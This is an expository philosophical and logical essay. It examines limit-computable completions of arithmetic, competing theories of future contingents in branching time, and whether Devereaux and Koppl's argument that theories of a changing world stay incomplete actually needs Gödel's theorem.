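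For instance, a system that revises proposals might replace "the ferry runs every day" with "the ferry runs every day without fog". If every revised version also fails, the system keeps revising that proposal forever and never settles any of the later ones. If this does not happen, and the system is consistent and uses classical logic, the proposals it eventually keeps for good form a complete theory.

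Dialectical and q-dialectical systems can reach exactly the same completions. For these completions, a program can calculate in advance a limit on how often each verdict will change, as with the binary counter. Amidei and colleagues found a p-dialectical system that reaches a completion of Peano arithmetic that the other two kinds cannot. They are more interested in which theories these systems can produce than in how well the systems describe mathematicians' work.

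### What the completed theory gets wrong

In 1975 the logician Robert Jeroslow proved that theories of this kind always leave some true sentences unproved. Let T be a consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic and everything that follows from its own theorems. If all of T's verdicts settle in the limit, then some true "never stops" sentence is not provable in T.

Godziszewski gives a short proof, which we can restate with a flashing lamp. Let F be the sentence "program D flashes only finitely often". In each round, D calculates the current verdict on whether T proves F, and flashes if the verdict is yes. D can refer to a sentence about itself by the method Gödel used to construct G.

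If T proves F, the verdict settles on yes, so D flashes in every round after some round n. The claim that D flashes in every round after n is a true "never stops" sentence, because a program that looks for an exception will run forever. If T proved this claim, T would also prove that D flashes infinitely often, which contradicts F, so T would be inconsistent.

If T does not prove F, the verdict settles on no, so there is a round n after which D never flashes. The statement that D never flashes after round n is also a true "never stops" sentence. T does not prove this sentence, because if it did, it would also prove F.

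In both cases, T does not prove the true statement that its own verdict on F stays the same after round n. If T is also complete, it proves that the verdict will change. T therefore implies that a program that runs until the verdict changes will stop, but the program runs forever.

Further trial and error will not correct this mistake. T is consistent, so the agent will never derive a contradiction from it. Watching the program does not help either, because it might still stop later, however long it has run.

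The lamp method is eventually right about every halting sentence, and an agent can use it for all of them. Problems arise only if the agent also accepts whatever follows from its current guesses. Suppose a lamp keeps flashing. After each flash, the agent guesses that there will be no more and infers that the lamp flashes only finitely often. The next flash refutes the guess, but the agent makes a new one that leads to the same conclusion. The agent withdraws each guess at most once, but if the lamp flashes forever, the agent always has a current reason for a false conclusion.

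Jeroslow called a sentence recurring if the agent keeps finding it justified, and stable if the agent eventually finds a single justification that lasts forever. In this example, "the lamp flashes only finitely often" is recurring but not stable.

No procedure, however clever, can eventually settle whether each sentence follows from Peano arithmetic and the true "never stops" sentences. This theory proves that a program's lamp flashes only finitely often exactly when that is true. A procedure that settled every such question would therefore settle in the limit whether any given program flashes its lamp infinitely often, and D showed that no procedure can do this.

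Godziszewski shows that the result is the same if we add only those true "never stops" sentences that Peano arithmetic leaves undecided, and concludes that undecidable sentences cannot be learned by trial and error. This conclusion goes too far, because an agent can use the lamp method to learn each of these sentences separately, though not the whole theory they generate.

An agent therefore has to give something up, as this comparison shows.

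| Theory or method | Accepts all logical consequences? | Leaves nothing open? | Do all verdicts settle? | Right about every program that never stops? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peano arithmetic | yes | no | yes | no, it leaves some open |
| Peano arithmetic completed by trial and error | yes | yes | yes | no, it gets some wrong |
| the lamp method | no | only for halting sentences | yes | yes |
| Peano arithmetic plus all true "never stops" sentences | yes | no | no | yes |
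| all truths about the whole numbers | yes | yes | no | yes |

### Guesses about guesses

An agent could go further and use a procedure in which each step is a question it can answer only in the limit. Such a procedure can settle whether a lamp flashes infinitely often. For each n, the agent asks whether the lamp will flash after round n, and guesses "no" until it does. If the lamp flashes infinitely often, the final answer is "yes" for every n, and otherwise it is "no" from some n onwards. The sequence of final answers therefore converges to the truth, but the agent needs one limit for each answer and another for the sequence.

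Petr Hájek showed in 1977 that a similar limitation holds at every level. *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* (Salehi and Seraji, 2016) presents his result alongside Jeroslow's. If a consistent theory contains Peano arithmetic and its verdicts settle after two nested limits, it must fail to prove some true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y ...". With three nested limits, it must fail to prove one of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z ...", and so on.

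No procedure with a fixed number of limits can accept exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Whatever the number, a formula of arithmetic can define the set of sentences that the procedure finally accepts. But Alfred Tarski proved in 1933 that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true sentences. Suppose a formula True(n) held exactly when n is the code of a true sentence. Gödel's method would then give a sentence L that is true if and only if True(code of L) is false. So L would be true exactly when it is not true, which is impossible. A richer language that covers sets of numbers can define truth for arithmetic, but not for itself.

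Tarski's theorem extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to theories that no program can list. A theory is definable if a formula of arithmetic picks out its axioms, and another formula can then pick out its theorems. If the theory were sound and complete, its theorems would be exactly the true sentences, so the second formula would define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Every sound definable theory of arithmetic is therefore incomplete. Salehi and Seraji show that the theory doesn't have to be fully sound, as long as it proves no false sentences up to a level of complexity that depends on how complicated the definition of its axioms is.

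However, Rosser's version of the theorem, which requires only consistency, holds for mechanical theories but fails for definable ones. Peano arithmetic completed by trial and error is a counterexample, since it is definable, consistent and complete. Salehi and Seraji report that two published proofs of a more general version of Rosser's theorem were wrong.

Such a counterexample can have simple axioms. If the verdict on a sentence A is "yes" in every round from k onwards, we can replace A with the axiom "A and k = k", which is equivalent to A but records when the verdict settled. A program can reject a false candidate by finding a "no" verdict in round k or later. So a program can list every sentence that is not an axiom, although no program can list the axioms.

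### Theories that confirm themselves

An agent can also make a theory fit the world by changing the world. Suppose the ferryman runs the ferry when the town predicts that it will run, and leaves it idle when the town predicts that it will be idle. Either forecast then comes true.

Pavlovic and Pavlovic (2023), in *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, count a theory as complete in a changing world if an agent can either update it so that it proves true statements or change the world it describes so that false statements become true. One of their examples is the witches' prophecy that Macbeth will be king, which leads him to kill the king. Another is a social network that attracts its first users by telling them that most of their friends have already joined.

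They offer two constructions that both use self-reference much as Gödel did. In the first, what happens depends on the agent's explanation, and they find an explanation that correctly predicts the result of giving it. In the second, a process changes over time, and they find an explanation that predicts both the process's outputs and how the explanation will need to change, so every later version matches the earlier predictions. They call such explanations testable but unfalsifiable, and suggest that chatbots might come to hold delusions of this kind. So far they have tried the constructions only on toy examples.

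A ferryman who runs the ferry only when it is forecast to be idle makes every forecast wrong. If explanations are computer programs, the first construction still produces one for this case, but the program runs forever without giving a forecast. A self-confirming explanation is therefore guaranteed to exist only if explanations are allowed to make no predictions.

The second construction starts from the process it explains and reproduces that process's outputs, so nobody can falsify the explanation. It becomes a delusion only when the process is the agent's own picture of the world and that picture is wrong.

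This kind of completeness also differs from completeness in logic. An agent can settle a false sentence by making it true, but that does not give it a way to find out truths it cannot influence. Pavlovic and Pavlovic also misstate the starting point when they call "γ or not γ" true but unprovable, where γ is their version of Gödel's sentence. Classical logic proves this disjunction, and the theory is incomplete because it proves neither γ nor its negation.

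### Revision when the facts change

Facts about a town can change, unlike facts about numbers. If the town's ferry runs every other day, "The ferry runs" is true one day and false the next, so an agent who is always right about this sentence must change its verdict every day forever. The agent can avoid this by adding dates. "The ferry runs on 3 May" keeps its truth value after that day, so the agent can settle it by checking once on 3 May.

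General claims about all dates are like sentences about programs. An agent can believe that the ferry never misses a day until it misses one, and so change its mind at most once. But no method can always settle whether the ferry runs on infinitely many days. A ferryman could run it whenever the agent's current verdict was "only finitely many" and leave it idle otherwise. The agent would then either settle on the wrong verdict or keep changing its mind forever.

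Verdicts can settle even when new vocabulary keeps arriving. Take again the case where two new words arrive at each step and the traveller can check only one. The hundredth word arrives at step 50, and a traveller who checks words in order of arrival reaches it at step 100. That traveller eventually checks every word, so every sentence settles. Yet at the end of every step, half of the words that have arrived are still unchecked, so the theory is never complete. This is compatible with Devereaux and Koppl's claim that the theory as a whole does not converge on the full theory.

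The order of checking matters. A traveller who always checks one of the two newest words never gets to the other, so half of the questions stay open forever. With checking in order of arrival, the wait keeps getting longer. By the time the traveller checks whether the cable car ran on a particular day, that day may be long past, and the traveller can settle the question only if someone kept a record.

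## The view that some statements about the future have no truth to settle yet

Anyone can check on 3 May whether "The ferry runs on 3 May" is true. If the ferryman has not yet decided on 2 May whether to work, it is less clear whether the sentence is already true or false that day. The views described so far assume that it is, because they treat one side of "A or not A" as always true, even if no agent can find out which.

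Some philosophers deny that there is yet a truth to settle about future contingents, which are statements about future events that are neither impossible nor inevitable. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and Betting* calls these philosophers "open futurists". They believe reality itself is unsettled, not just our knowledge of it.

### The sea battle and the argument for fatalism

In *De Interpretatione* 9, Aristotle discusses whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow. He considers an argument that everything happens by necessity. If a thing is white now, it was always true to say that it would be white. But if that was always true, the thing could not have failed to become white. The same holds for every event, so nothing happens by chance and there is no point in deliberating.

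The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* gives a fuller version based on the work of Richard of Lavenham, a logician who wrote in about 1380. The version below uses the ferry example, and something is "unpreventable" if nobody can do anything about it any more.

1. Either the ferry will run tomorrow or it will stay idle tomorrow.
2. If it will run tomorrow, then yesterday it was true that it would run in two days.
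3. If something about the past is true, it is now unpreventable.
4. So if the ferry will run tomorrow, it is now unpreventable that yesterday it was going to run in two days.
5. If that is unpreventable, then so is the ferry's running tomorrow, because one guarantees the other.
6. So if the ferry will run tomorrow, its running is unpreventable. By the same reasoning, if it will stay idle, its staying idle is unpreventable.
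7. So whatever the ferry does tomorrow is already unpreventable.

The argument says nothing about causes, so it would apply even if the ferryman planned to decide by tossing a coin.

Aristotle rejects the conclusion. He says it is necessary that a sea battle will or will not take place tomorrow, but neither outcome is necessary by itself. His view on whether either prediction is true yet is less clear. In the modern translation, one of the two predictions may be true rather than the other, "yet not already true or false". In an older translation, *On interpretation, chapter 9*, he says that one must be true and the other false, though we cannot say determinately which, but also that neither can be actually true or actually false yet.

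### A third truth value

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz thought that future contingents are neither true nor false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jan Łukasiewicz* (2014), he worked out a logic with three truth values in 1917 to defend human freedom. The Open Logic Project's *Łukasiewicz logic* quotes his example, the sentence "I shall be in Warsaw at noon on 21 December of next year". He reasoned that if the sentence were true now, he would have to be there, and if it were false now, he could not be there. He therefore gave it a third value, ½, between 0 for false and 1 for true.

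In his system, "not" turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1 but leaves ½ unchanged. "Or" takes the higher of the two values, and "and" takes the lower.

| A | not A | A or not A | A and not A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When A has the value ½, "A or not A" also has the value ½, so it is not true. This blocks the fatalist argument at step 1. However, "the ferry will run and it will not run" also gets ½, although it cannot turn out true.

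The rule for "if" causes more trouble, because it can give different values to sentences that are equivalent in classical logic. Łukasiewicz gave "if A then B" the value 1 when both parts are ½, because he wanted "if A then A" always to be true. In classical logic, "if A then not A" is equivalent to "not A", so we can reword excluded middle, "A or not A", as "not (if A then not A), or not (if not A then A)". When A is ½, the original wording is undetermined, but both conditionals in the new wording have the value 1, so the reworded sentence is false.

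Arthur Prior, who founded the modern logic of tenses, pointed out in 1953 that changing the table would not help. If A and "not A" both have the value ½, any table must give "A or not A" the same value as "A or A". But "the ferry will run or it will not" seems plainly true, while "the ferry will run or it will run" is as undetermined as "the ferry will run".

Łukasiewicz later allowed every number between 0 and 1 as a truth value. *Eternalism and Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2025) discusses Sudbery's 2017 argument that quantum mechanics requires such values for statements about the future. The paper replies that the future could exist even if the laws are indeterministic, because several futures might exist as different branches of reality.

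### Truth on every possible future

In 1958 Saul Kripke suggested to Prior that time could be shaped like a tree, with a single past and many possible futures. Richmond Thomason used such trees in 1970 to define truth for future contingents. He restates the theory in *Truth After the Fact in Indeterminist Tense Logic* (2007).

To define truth today, we first work out whether a sentence would be true on each branch if that branch were the future. The sentence is then true today if it is true on every branch, false if it is false on every branch, and otherwise neither. Suppose the only open question is whether the ferry will run tomorrow, so there are two branches.

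| Sentence | If the ferry runs | If it stays idle | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry will run | true | false | neither |
| The ferry will stay idle | false | true | neither |
| It will run or it will stay idle | true | true | true |
| It will run and it will stay idle | false | false | false |

Thomason calls this excluded middle without bivalence. Bivalence is the principle that every sentence is either true or false. The theory avoids Prior's objection because it evaluates the whole sentence on each branch, instead of combining today's values for the parts.

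It rejects the fatalist argument at step 3. On the branch where the ferry runs, it is true that yesterday the ferry was going to run in two days. But the ferryman can still prevent this by staying at home.

This solution changes some familiar rules of reasoning, including proof by cases, which is valid in classical logic but fails here. If "the ferry will run" were true today, it would be true on every branch, so the ferry's running would be unpreventable. The same goes for "the ferry will stay idle". One of these two sentences must hold, yet we cannot conclude that one of the outcomes is unpreventable.

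Thomason also notes that once the ferry has run, people naturally say yesterday's prediction was true, although by his definition it was neither true nor false. To solve this problem, he proposed in 2007 that when we look back from a later moment, we should consider only the branches that pass through that moment. The philosopher John MacFarlane has a similar solution, in which truth depends partly on when someone assesses the prediction. Yesterday's prediction is therefore true as assessed today, even though it is not true as assessed yesterday.

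### The view that all such predictions are false

Prior preferred to say that "the ferry will run" means that it runs on every possible future. If the matter is open, "the ferry will run" and "the ferry will stay idle" are both false. Patrick Todd's *Précis of The Open Future* also defends the view that both are false.

This keeps bivalence and "A or not A", because "it is not the case that the ferry will run" is true. But we then have to distinguish that sentence from "the ferry will not run", which is false. Few English speakers would hear a difference. We also have to deny that the ferry either will run or will stay idle.

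According to Bigg and Miller's summary in *On the idea that all future tensed contingents are false*, Todd reasons that if only the present exists, then only the present and the laws of nature could make a prediction true, and these do not guarantee that the ferry will run. Wasserman (2025), in *Todd on the open future*, objects that Todd does not need the premise that there are no basic facts about the future, and that he has not supported his account of "will".

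Todd thinks Thomason concedes too much. In a lottery with two tickets, "ticket 1 will win or ticket 2 will win" is true on Thomason's theory. According to Todd, this implies that one of the tickets is the one that will win, though there is no fact about which. He similarly objects that the theory implies that one of the possible futures is the actual one. MacFarlane denies that it implies this.

Todd and Brian Rabern also argue against calling a prediction true in hindsight. Their argument considers a being that at every moment believes exactly what is true. On 2 May there is no truth about whether the ferry will run the next day, so the being has no belief about it. But if the ferry runs on 3 May and we then say the prediction was true on 2 May, we must also say the being believed it on 2 May, which would make its belief that day depend on what happened the day after.

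MacFarlane replies that such a being's beliefs might not be settled at the time, or that knowing everything might not require believing exactly what is true. De Florio and Frigerio (2023) propose a theory that separates the time a sentence is about from the perspective of the person evaluating it, and argue that this avoids the problem.

Todd's own view also implies that if someone predicts that the ferry will run and it does, the prediction was still false. Todd admits that this is hard to accept, but thinks that anyone who believes in an open future is committed to something like it.

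### The view that one side is already true

In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham held that future contingents are already true or false, although only God knows which. He too rejected step 3. "Yesterday it was true that the ferry would run in two days" is grammatically about the past, but its truth depends on what happens tomorrow. Philosophers now call such a truth a soft fact. If the ferryman stays at home, he does not change the past, because the sentence was never true.

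For a follower of Ockham, one branch of the tree is the actual future. Critics ask what could make that branch special today if the others are really possible. The Ockhamist can answer that tomorrow's events make the prediction true, so nothing about today makes the branch special. Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green objected that we also talk about what would happen on branches that are not actual, as in "the coin will land heads, but it could land tails, and then it would land tails again". The theory therefore needs a privileged future for every possible moment, not just the present one.

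One can also keep bivalence without choosing a branch. *Future Contingency and Classical Indeterminism* describes an approach on which every statement is true or false, but "A or B" can be determinately true even when neither A nor B is. This keeps all the rules of classical logic, including proof by cases.

Hattiangadi and Besson (2014), in *The open future, bivalence and assertion*, argue that our ordinary judgments about when people may assert predictions conflict with the claim that those predictions are neither true nor false.

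The dispute continues, even over where the fatalist argument goes wrong. *Logic for conditional strong historical necessity in branching time* (2024) accepts all the premises of Lavenham's argument but denies that the conclusion follows. *Branching Time, Fatalism, and Possibilities* (2024) argues that a related argument, about what might happen, poses a problem for theories based on trees.

### The intuitionist reading of "or"

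Under the intuitionist rule, a person may assert "A or B" only if they can assert A or can assert B. Nobody can yet assert either that the ferry will run tomorrow or that it will not, so nobody may assert the disjunction "the ferry will run tomorrow or it will not."

Łukasiewicz says that A has a third value, but an intuitionist does not. An intuitionist cannot even deny "A or not A". Denying it would require denying A, which means asserting "not A". But "A or not A" follows from "not A", so the denial contradicts itself. The intuitionist can only wait until either A or "not A" becomes assertible.

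*Indeterminism in Physics and Intuitionistic Mathematics* (2020) compares an open future to a number whose digits come into existence over time. Suppose the town writes a number in binary, starting with "0." and adding a 1 for each day the ferry runs and a 0 for each day it stays idle. The number is greater than zero if the ferry ever runs. After a hundred idle days, every digit so far is 0, and nothing may yet determine whether a 1 will follow. *Classical and intuitionistic mathematical languages shape our understanding of time in physics* (2020) argues that the law of excluded middle applies to unfinished processes only if we imagine looking back from the "end of time".

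However, the intuitionist rule also applies to questions that are already settled. Suppose nobody can find out whether the ferry ran on a certain day in 1720, because the records burned. Presumably it either ran or did not, but an intuitionist is not allowed to assert this. *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) raises this kind of difficulty. A physicist might want excluded middle to fail for an open future but to hold wherever the physical facts are settled. Intuitionist methods cannot decide some settled statements, which the paper gives as a reason to doubt that intuitionist mathematics can describe such a theory.

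### A gap in the world and a gap in a theory

Thomason's definition of truth has the same form as the rule for what a theory proves, but uses possible futures in place of the states that the axioms allow. *From Knowledge to Conjectures* (2025) describes the general method of starting with truth values for some sentences and considering every way of filling in the rest.

Suppose the river town could be in any of the four states its two axioms allow tomorrow, and nothing yet determines which. The town's theory proves 16 sentences about tomorrow, refutes 16 and leaves 224 open. By Thomason's definition, the proved sentences are true today, the refuted ones are false, and the open ones are neither. The theory's undecidable disjunctions are exactly the disjunctions that are true today even though neither side is true.

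If the town is already in one of the four states, 112 of the 224 open sentences are true, and the theory fails to prove them. If tomorrow is still open, none of the 224 is true, so the theory already proves every truth there is. In that case the theory is incomplete in the logician's sense, but it does not leave a question open in Devereaux and Koppl's sense. Any axiom added to settle one of the 224 sentences would not be true today.

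The agent cannot tell from the theory alone which situation it is in. If the ferry company has irrevocably cancelled tomorrow's service but the traveller has not heard, a phone call will settle the matter, whereas if the ferryman is going to decide by tossing a coin in the morning, the traveller can only wait.

Some undecidable sentences about the future are not future contingents. If the computer at the ferry landing cannot break down, its program already determines whether the lamp will ever light, so the lamp does the same thing in every possible future. "The lamp will never light" can therefore be true today even though the agent's theory cannot prove it.

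### Sentences with words that do not exist yet

Thomason's definition starts with a fixed set of basic sentences for the whole tree, so it does not directly cover new words. But once people have the word "cable car", they can ask whether "a cable car will open here" was true a century earlier, when nobody could have said it. Aristotle thought that a prediction's truth depends on how things are, not on whether anyone makes it.

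Suppose a cable car did open, but its opening was not inevitable a century earlier. On Ockham's view, the sentence was already true then. On Thomason's original theory it was neither true nor false, for Todd it was false, and for MacFarlane it is true as assessed now. The answers are the same for the ferry, so the missing word alone makes no difference.

Lacking a word for something is a different problem from there being no fact about it yet. A traveller may lack a word for a cable car that is already running, or may have every word needed to ask how a coin will land before anyone has tossed it. People can also sometimes describe future things without special words for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is "the first astronaut to go to Mars", which may refer to someone not yet born. The townspeople could say "someone will invent a new way out of town" before anyone thinks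 of a cable car.

All these answers assume that the possible futures already existed a century ago, even if nobody could describe them. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) questions the usual picture of forking paths, in which the alternatives in a sense exist or can be stated in advance. It describes another in which the distant future is indefinite and present conditions leave it largely undetermined. This is close to Kauffman's view that nobody can list what evolution might produce. If there was no definite set of possible futures a century ago, "true on every possible future" had no definite meaning for a sentence about cable cars.

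The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one system in which new possibilities can appear, because a branch that is not available now may become available later. But the tree includes that branch, and the basic sentences that describe it, from the start. The system can therefore represent a new possibility appearing, but not people acquiring the concepts they need to describe it.

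## Whether the argument from a changing world needs Gödel's theorem

Devereaux and Koppl use new vocabulary and Gödel's theorem to argue that an observer's theory of a changing world is always incomplete. In a footnote, they say that undecidable disjunctions already follow from the definition of an open-ended process, and that they need Gödel's theorem only to prove that revision does not converge on the full theory.

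"Undecidable disjunctions and incomplete theories" is right about undecidable disjunctions, although it needs a stronger definition than the one it gives. Its claim about revision can mean either that no observer ever holds the full theory or that some question stays open forever. New words are enough to prove the first claim but not the second. Gödel's theorem proves the second, but only for subjects like arithmetic, and only if nothing outside the observer's reasoning supplies the answers.

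The appendix to their paper has 19 numbered results. Most of them hold, some only after repair.

| Result | Claim | Does it hold? | Does it need Gödel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | nobody can deduce the next theory from the present one | yes | no |
| Corollary 1 | observers cannot infer a path to the full theory | only if "infer" means "deduce in advance" | no |
| Propositions 2 and 3 | an observer has only some of the general truths | after repair | no |
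| Proposition 4 | the decision procedure covers the whole known-world | yes, by definition | no |
| Proposition 5, Lemma 1, Theorem 2 | the decision procedure does not cover every sentence about the world | yes | no |
| Proposition 6, Corollaries 2 and 3 | common knowledge fails, and people can agree to disagree | after repair | no |
| Proposition 7 | no observer has a complete theory of the world | after repair | no |
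| Theorem 3 | a complete theory is undecidable exactly when it is not mechanical | yes | no |
| Theorems 4 and 5 | no procedure decides every sentence of a theory with arithmetic | after repair | yes |
| Corollary 4 | no observer's theory is ever the full theory | yes | no |
| Proposition 8 | no algorithm settles every question as it comes up | after repair, for arithmetic | yes |
| Corollary 5 | a full theory built by an algorithm is undecidable | after repair | yes |
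| Lemma 2 | every observer's theory has infinitely many undecidable disjunctions | the proof fails, but the claim is true for theories with arithmetic | yes, for gaps in the observer's own vocabulary |

### Strengthening the definition

Two definitions in the appendix contain slips. The appendix defines a theory as consistent if no sentence A is both provable and not provable in it, and as complete if every sentence A is either provable or not provable in it. Every theory meets both conditions. Replacing "A is not provable" with "'not A' is provable" gives the usual definitions.

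The definition of an open-ended process has a more serious problem. It requires only that each step's vocabulary contain a predicate that the previous step's lacked, and that predicate may be definable. In *Definability, decidability, complexity*, Cegielski (1996) calls a predicate definable in a theory if the theory proves that the predicate applies to exactly the things that satisfy some formula in the rest of the vocabulary.

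The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions gives two traditional criteria for introducing a word by definition. The definition should be conservative, meaning that adding it proves nothing new in the old vocabulary, and the word should be eliminable, meaning that every sentence containing it is equivalent to one without it. A definition that meets both criteria cannot make a complete theory incomplete, because the theory already settles the old-vocabulary equivalent of every sentence that uses the new word.

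Suppose people in the river town coin a new abbreviation every day. "Passable" means "R or B", "cut off" means "not passable and not F", and so on. This process is open-ended by Devereaux and Koppl's definition. But a traveller who has checked the road, the bridge and the ferry can have a complete theory every day by adding each new definition as an axiom.

People can also define a word by pointing. In the encyclopedia's example, someone looking at a bush says "let the insect on that branch be called 'Charlie'". The language may have had no way to pick out that insect before, so the name may not be eliminable. A traveller can learn "cable car" when someone points at one, and can still use the word to ask new questions.

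Requiring the new predicate to be undefinable is not quite enough to guarantee that the enlarged theory is incomplete. Suppose a theory's only axioms state that there are infinitely many docks. We then add the word "blue", with axioms stating that infinitely many docks are blue and infinitely many are not. "Blue" is undefinable, because the old vocabulary cannot distinguish one dock from another. Yet the enlarged theory is complete. If it left a sentence open, that sentence would be true in one countable collection of docks satisfying the axioms and false in another. But we can match the docks of any two such collections one to one, blue with blue and non-blue with non-blue, so the same sentences are true in both.

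Devereaux and Koppl's definition also compares each step only with the one before. A traveller who alternates each season between words for ferries and words for sledges, forgetting one set when taking up the other, satisfies the definition with only two vocabularies.

A better definition requires that observers keep their old words, that they gain at least one new word at each step, and that their axioms, including any that come with the new word, leave some sentence containing it undecided.

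This definition produces gaps without any arithmetic. Let A be the open sentence. Before the observer has the new word, they cannot state A, so their theory lacks whichever of A and "not A" is true. Once they have the word, their theory proves the undecidable disjunction "A or not A" but proves neither A nor "not A". The argument works even for the river town, whose theory is far too weak for Gödel's theorem.

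### The results that depend on new words

The proofs of Proposition 5, Lemma 1, Theorem 2 and Proposition 7 all depend on one fact, that an observer's decision procedure assigns no value to a sentence containing a word the observer lacks. Proposition 7 can be true under the original definition merely because an observer lacks an abbreviation, whereas under the stronger definition the observer's theory lacks a truth that the old vocabulary does not express.

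Proposition 2 states that an observer's list of tautologies, here the general truths of the observer's theory, is the same as the observer's set of predicates. This is a mistake, because tautologies are sentences and predicates are words. But each predicate appears in some tautology, such as "C or not C", so the list still determines the set of predicates, which is enough for Proposition 3.

Proposition 3 states that the observer's tautologies are a proper subset of the full theory's. This is not true when the observer believes something false. For example, when the town opens its cable car and closes both the road and the bridge, the axiom "R or B" belongs to the traveller's theory but not to the full one. The proof still shows that the observer lacks some of the general truths.

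The results about common knowledge need an extra assumption. The definition of an open-ended process concerns one person, so two travellers who always walk together could each have an open-ended process and still meet the same new things and adopt the same words, so that their vocabularies never differ. The proof of Proposition 6 includes the claim, without an argument, that this does not happen in general. That claim is close to the conjecture that Devereaux and Koppl support only with a sketch. If we assume instead that one traveller has a word that the other can neither use nor define, facts that require the word are not common knowledge between them.

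Corollary 3, that people can agree to disagree, also needs a further step. Without common knowledge, Aumann's theorem no longer rules out disagreement, but this does not show that anyone disagrees. To show that disagreement is possible, we need only one example, such as the two travellers who disagree about whether people can leave town because only one of them has heard of the cable car.

Outside the appendix, Devereaux and Koppl also give a proof that knowledge is non-ergodic. They treat a person's knowledge, which is a set of sentences, as a quantity with an average, and argue that the person cannot calculate this average because part of it depends on future states. But being unable to calculate a long-run average does not make a process non-ergodic. Nobody can see all the future tosses of a fair coin, yet the share of heads still approaches one half. A better argument uses a number, such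 as the size of the observer's vocabulary. If observers keep their words and gain one at each step, the average size over the first n steps is roughly n/2, so it never settles at any value.

### Always an open question, or a question that is always open

According to Corollary 1, observers cannot in general infer a path of revision to the full theory, because nobody can deduce the next theory from the present one. This is true if "infer" means deducing the whole path in advance. But a traveller who could not have deduced that the town would build a cable car can still find out later that it did, and whether the cable car is running.

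Suppose the town opens a new attraction with its own name each morning, and each afternoon the traveller learns whether the previous day's attraction is free to enter. The answers never change, and they are independent of everything else the traveller knows.

| Afternoon | Attractions named so far | Questions settled | Question still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| day 1 | 1 | none | attraction 1 |
| day 2 | 2 | attraction 1 | attraction 2 |
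| day 3 | 3 | attractions 1 and 2 | attraction 3 |
| day 100 | 100 | attractions 1 to 99 | attraction 100 |

The traveller's theory is incomplete every day. But any sentence about the attractions contains only finitely many words, so the traveller settles it no later than a day after the last of those words arrives.

"At every time, some question is open" is true here, but "some question is open at every time" is false. The order of "every" and "some" matters because the first sentence allows a different question each day, while the second requires a single question that nobody ever settles. In the same way, a shop can have a queue all day even though it serves every customer.

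New vocabulary proves only that at every time some question is open. Every question may still be settled at some time. If we combine everything the traveller settles over all the days into one theory, U, then U is a complete theory of the attractions, even though the traveller's theory is incomplete on every day.

Whether the traveller converges on the full theory depends on what "converge" means. The arrival of new words is enough to show that the traveller never has the full theory on any day. Corollary 4 makes the same claim for theories with arithmetic, and it doesn't need Gödel's theorem either. But each sentence eventually receives the correct verdict and keeps it, which is the usual meaning of convergence for an infinite sequence.

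### When Gödel's theorem keeps a question open

For a mechanical reasoner about arithmetic, Gödel's theorem does prove that one question stays open forever. Suppose a program starts with basic arithmetic and adds new axioms forever, without withdrawing any or becoming inconsistent. Let V be the theory containing the starting axioms and all those the program ever adds. V is mechanical, because running the program lists its axioms. It is also consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, and the program would have all of them by some step and so be inconsistent itself. By Rosser's version of Gödel's theorem, V has an undecidable sentence. Every theory along the way is part of V, so that sentence is open at every step.

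This argument doesn't require the vocabulary to change. Cheng (2020), in *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, defines a theory as essentially incomplete if every consistent extension of it in the same language, with axioms that a program can recognise, is incomplete. Adding new words to basic arithmetic doesn't settle every sentence about numbers either, because the purely arithmetical sentences that the extended theory proves still form a consistent theory whose theorems a program can list, and any such theory leaves some sentence about numbers undecided.

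A reasoner who can also withdraw axioms may eventually leave no question open. But by Jeroslow's result, if all the verdicts settle, the reasoner gets some true "never stops" sentence wrong.

Observations are different because they come from outside the reasoner. Suppose the town decides whether each attraction is free by tossing a coin. There are only countably many programs but uncountably many endless sequences of tosses, so almost certainly no program could list the results. U is then not mechanical, so Gödel's theorem does not prevent it from being complete, and for the attractions it is complete.

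These observations do not help with arithmetic, however. Suppose the traveller also knows Peano arithmetic and uses facts about attractions to prove a sentence about numbers. We can rewrite the proof by replacing each true statement that an attraction is free with "0 = 0" and each false one with "0 = 1". The result is a proof from Peano arithmetic alone. So the traveller eventually settles every question about the attractions but leaves open the same arithmetical questions as before.

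Devereaux and Koppl assume that everyone's theory contains Peano arithmetic, as they say all the major theories of physical and social systems do. If the full theory includes all the truths of arithmetic and the observations have no bearing on numbers, this traveller never converges on it because of Gödel's theorem. This version of their footnote is correct, but it doesn't depend on a changing world, since the same questions about numbers would stay open in a town where nothing new happened.

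### Proposition 8

Proposition 8 concerns an algorithm that decides undecidable disjunctions as an observer encounters them and adds the answers to the observer's theory. Devereaux and Koppl conclude that there is always some sentence it cannot decide. Their proof has three problems.

The argument starts from the claim that, for some sentence A, the observer's theory does not prove "A or not A". In classical logic, a theory proves this for every A in its language. The claim is therefore true only if A contains a word that the observer lacks, and then the theory fails to prove "A or not A" because it cannot express it, not because the disjunction is undecidable.

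In *Creative evolution in economics*, Devereaux and colleagues say that the theory of the adjacent possible requires intuitionistic logic, in which observers cannot assume the law of excluded middle. This suggests a possible way out, because in that logic a traveller with no axioms about the road could express "R or not R" without being able to prove it. But the appendix would need rewriting to use this logic. Its decision procedure counts exactly one of A and "not A" as true for every A. Its observers also accept the axioms of ZFC (ZF set theory with the axiom of choice), which imply excluded middle even in intuitionistic logic.

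Devereaux and Koppl then argue that the algorithm never halts, because if it halted, the observer would have a complete theory. They infer that some sentence remains undecided however long the algorithm runs. This follows only if the undecided sentence can be a different one at different times. The algorithm could still decide every sentence eventually, because a process that never ends can reach every item on an endless list, as the traveller does with the attractions.

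The third problem is the assumption of an algorithm. Someone who checks whether an attraction is free is not calculating the answer, so a limit on algorithms does not restrict what that person can learn. If a program could also generate all the observations, we could treat the traveller and the town as a single program, and the argument about V would apply to any arithmetic in the traveller's theory.

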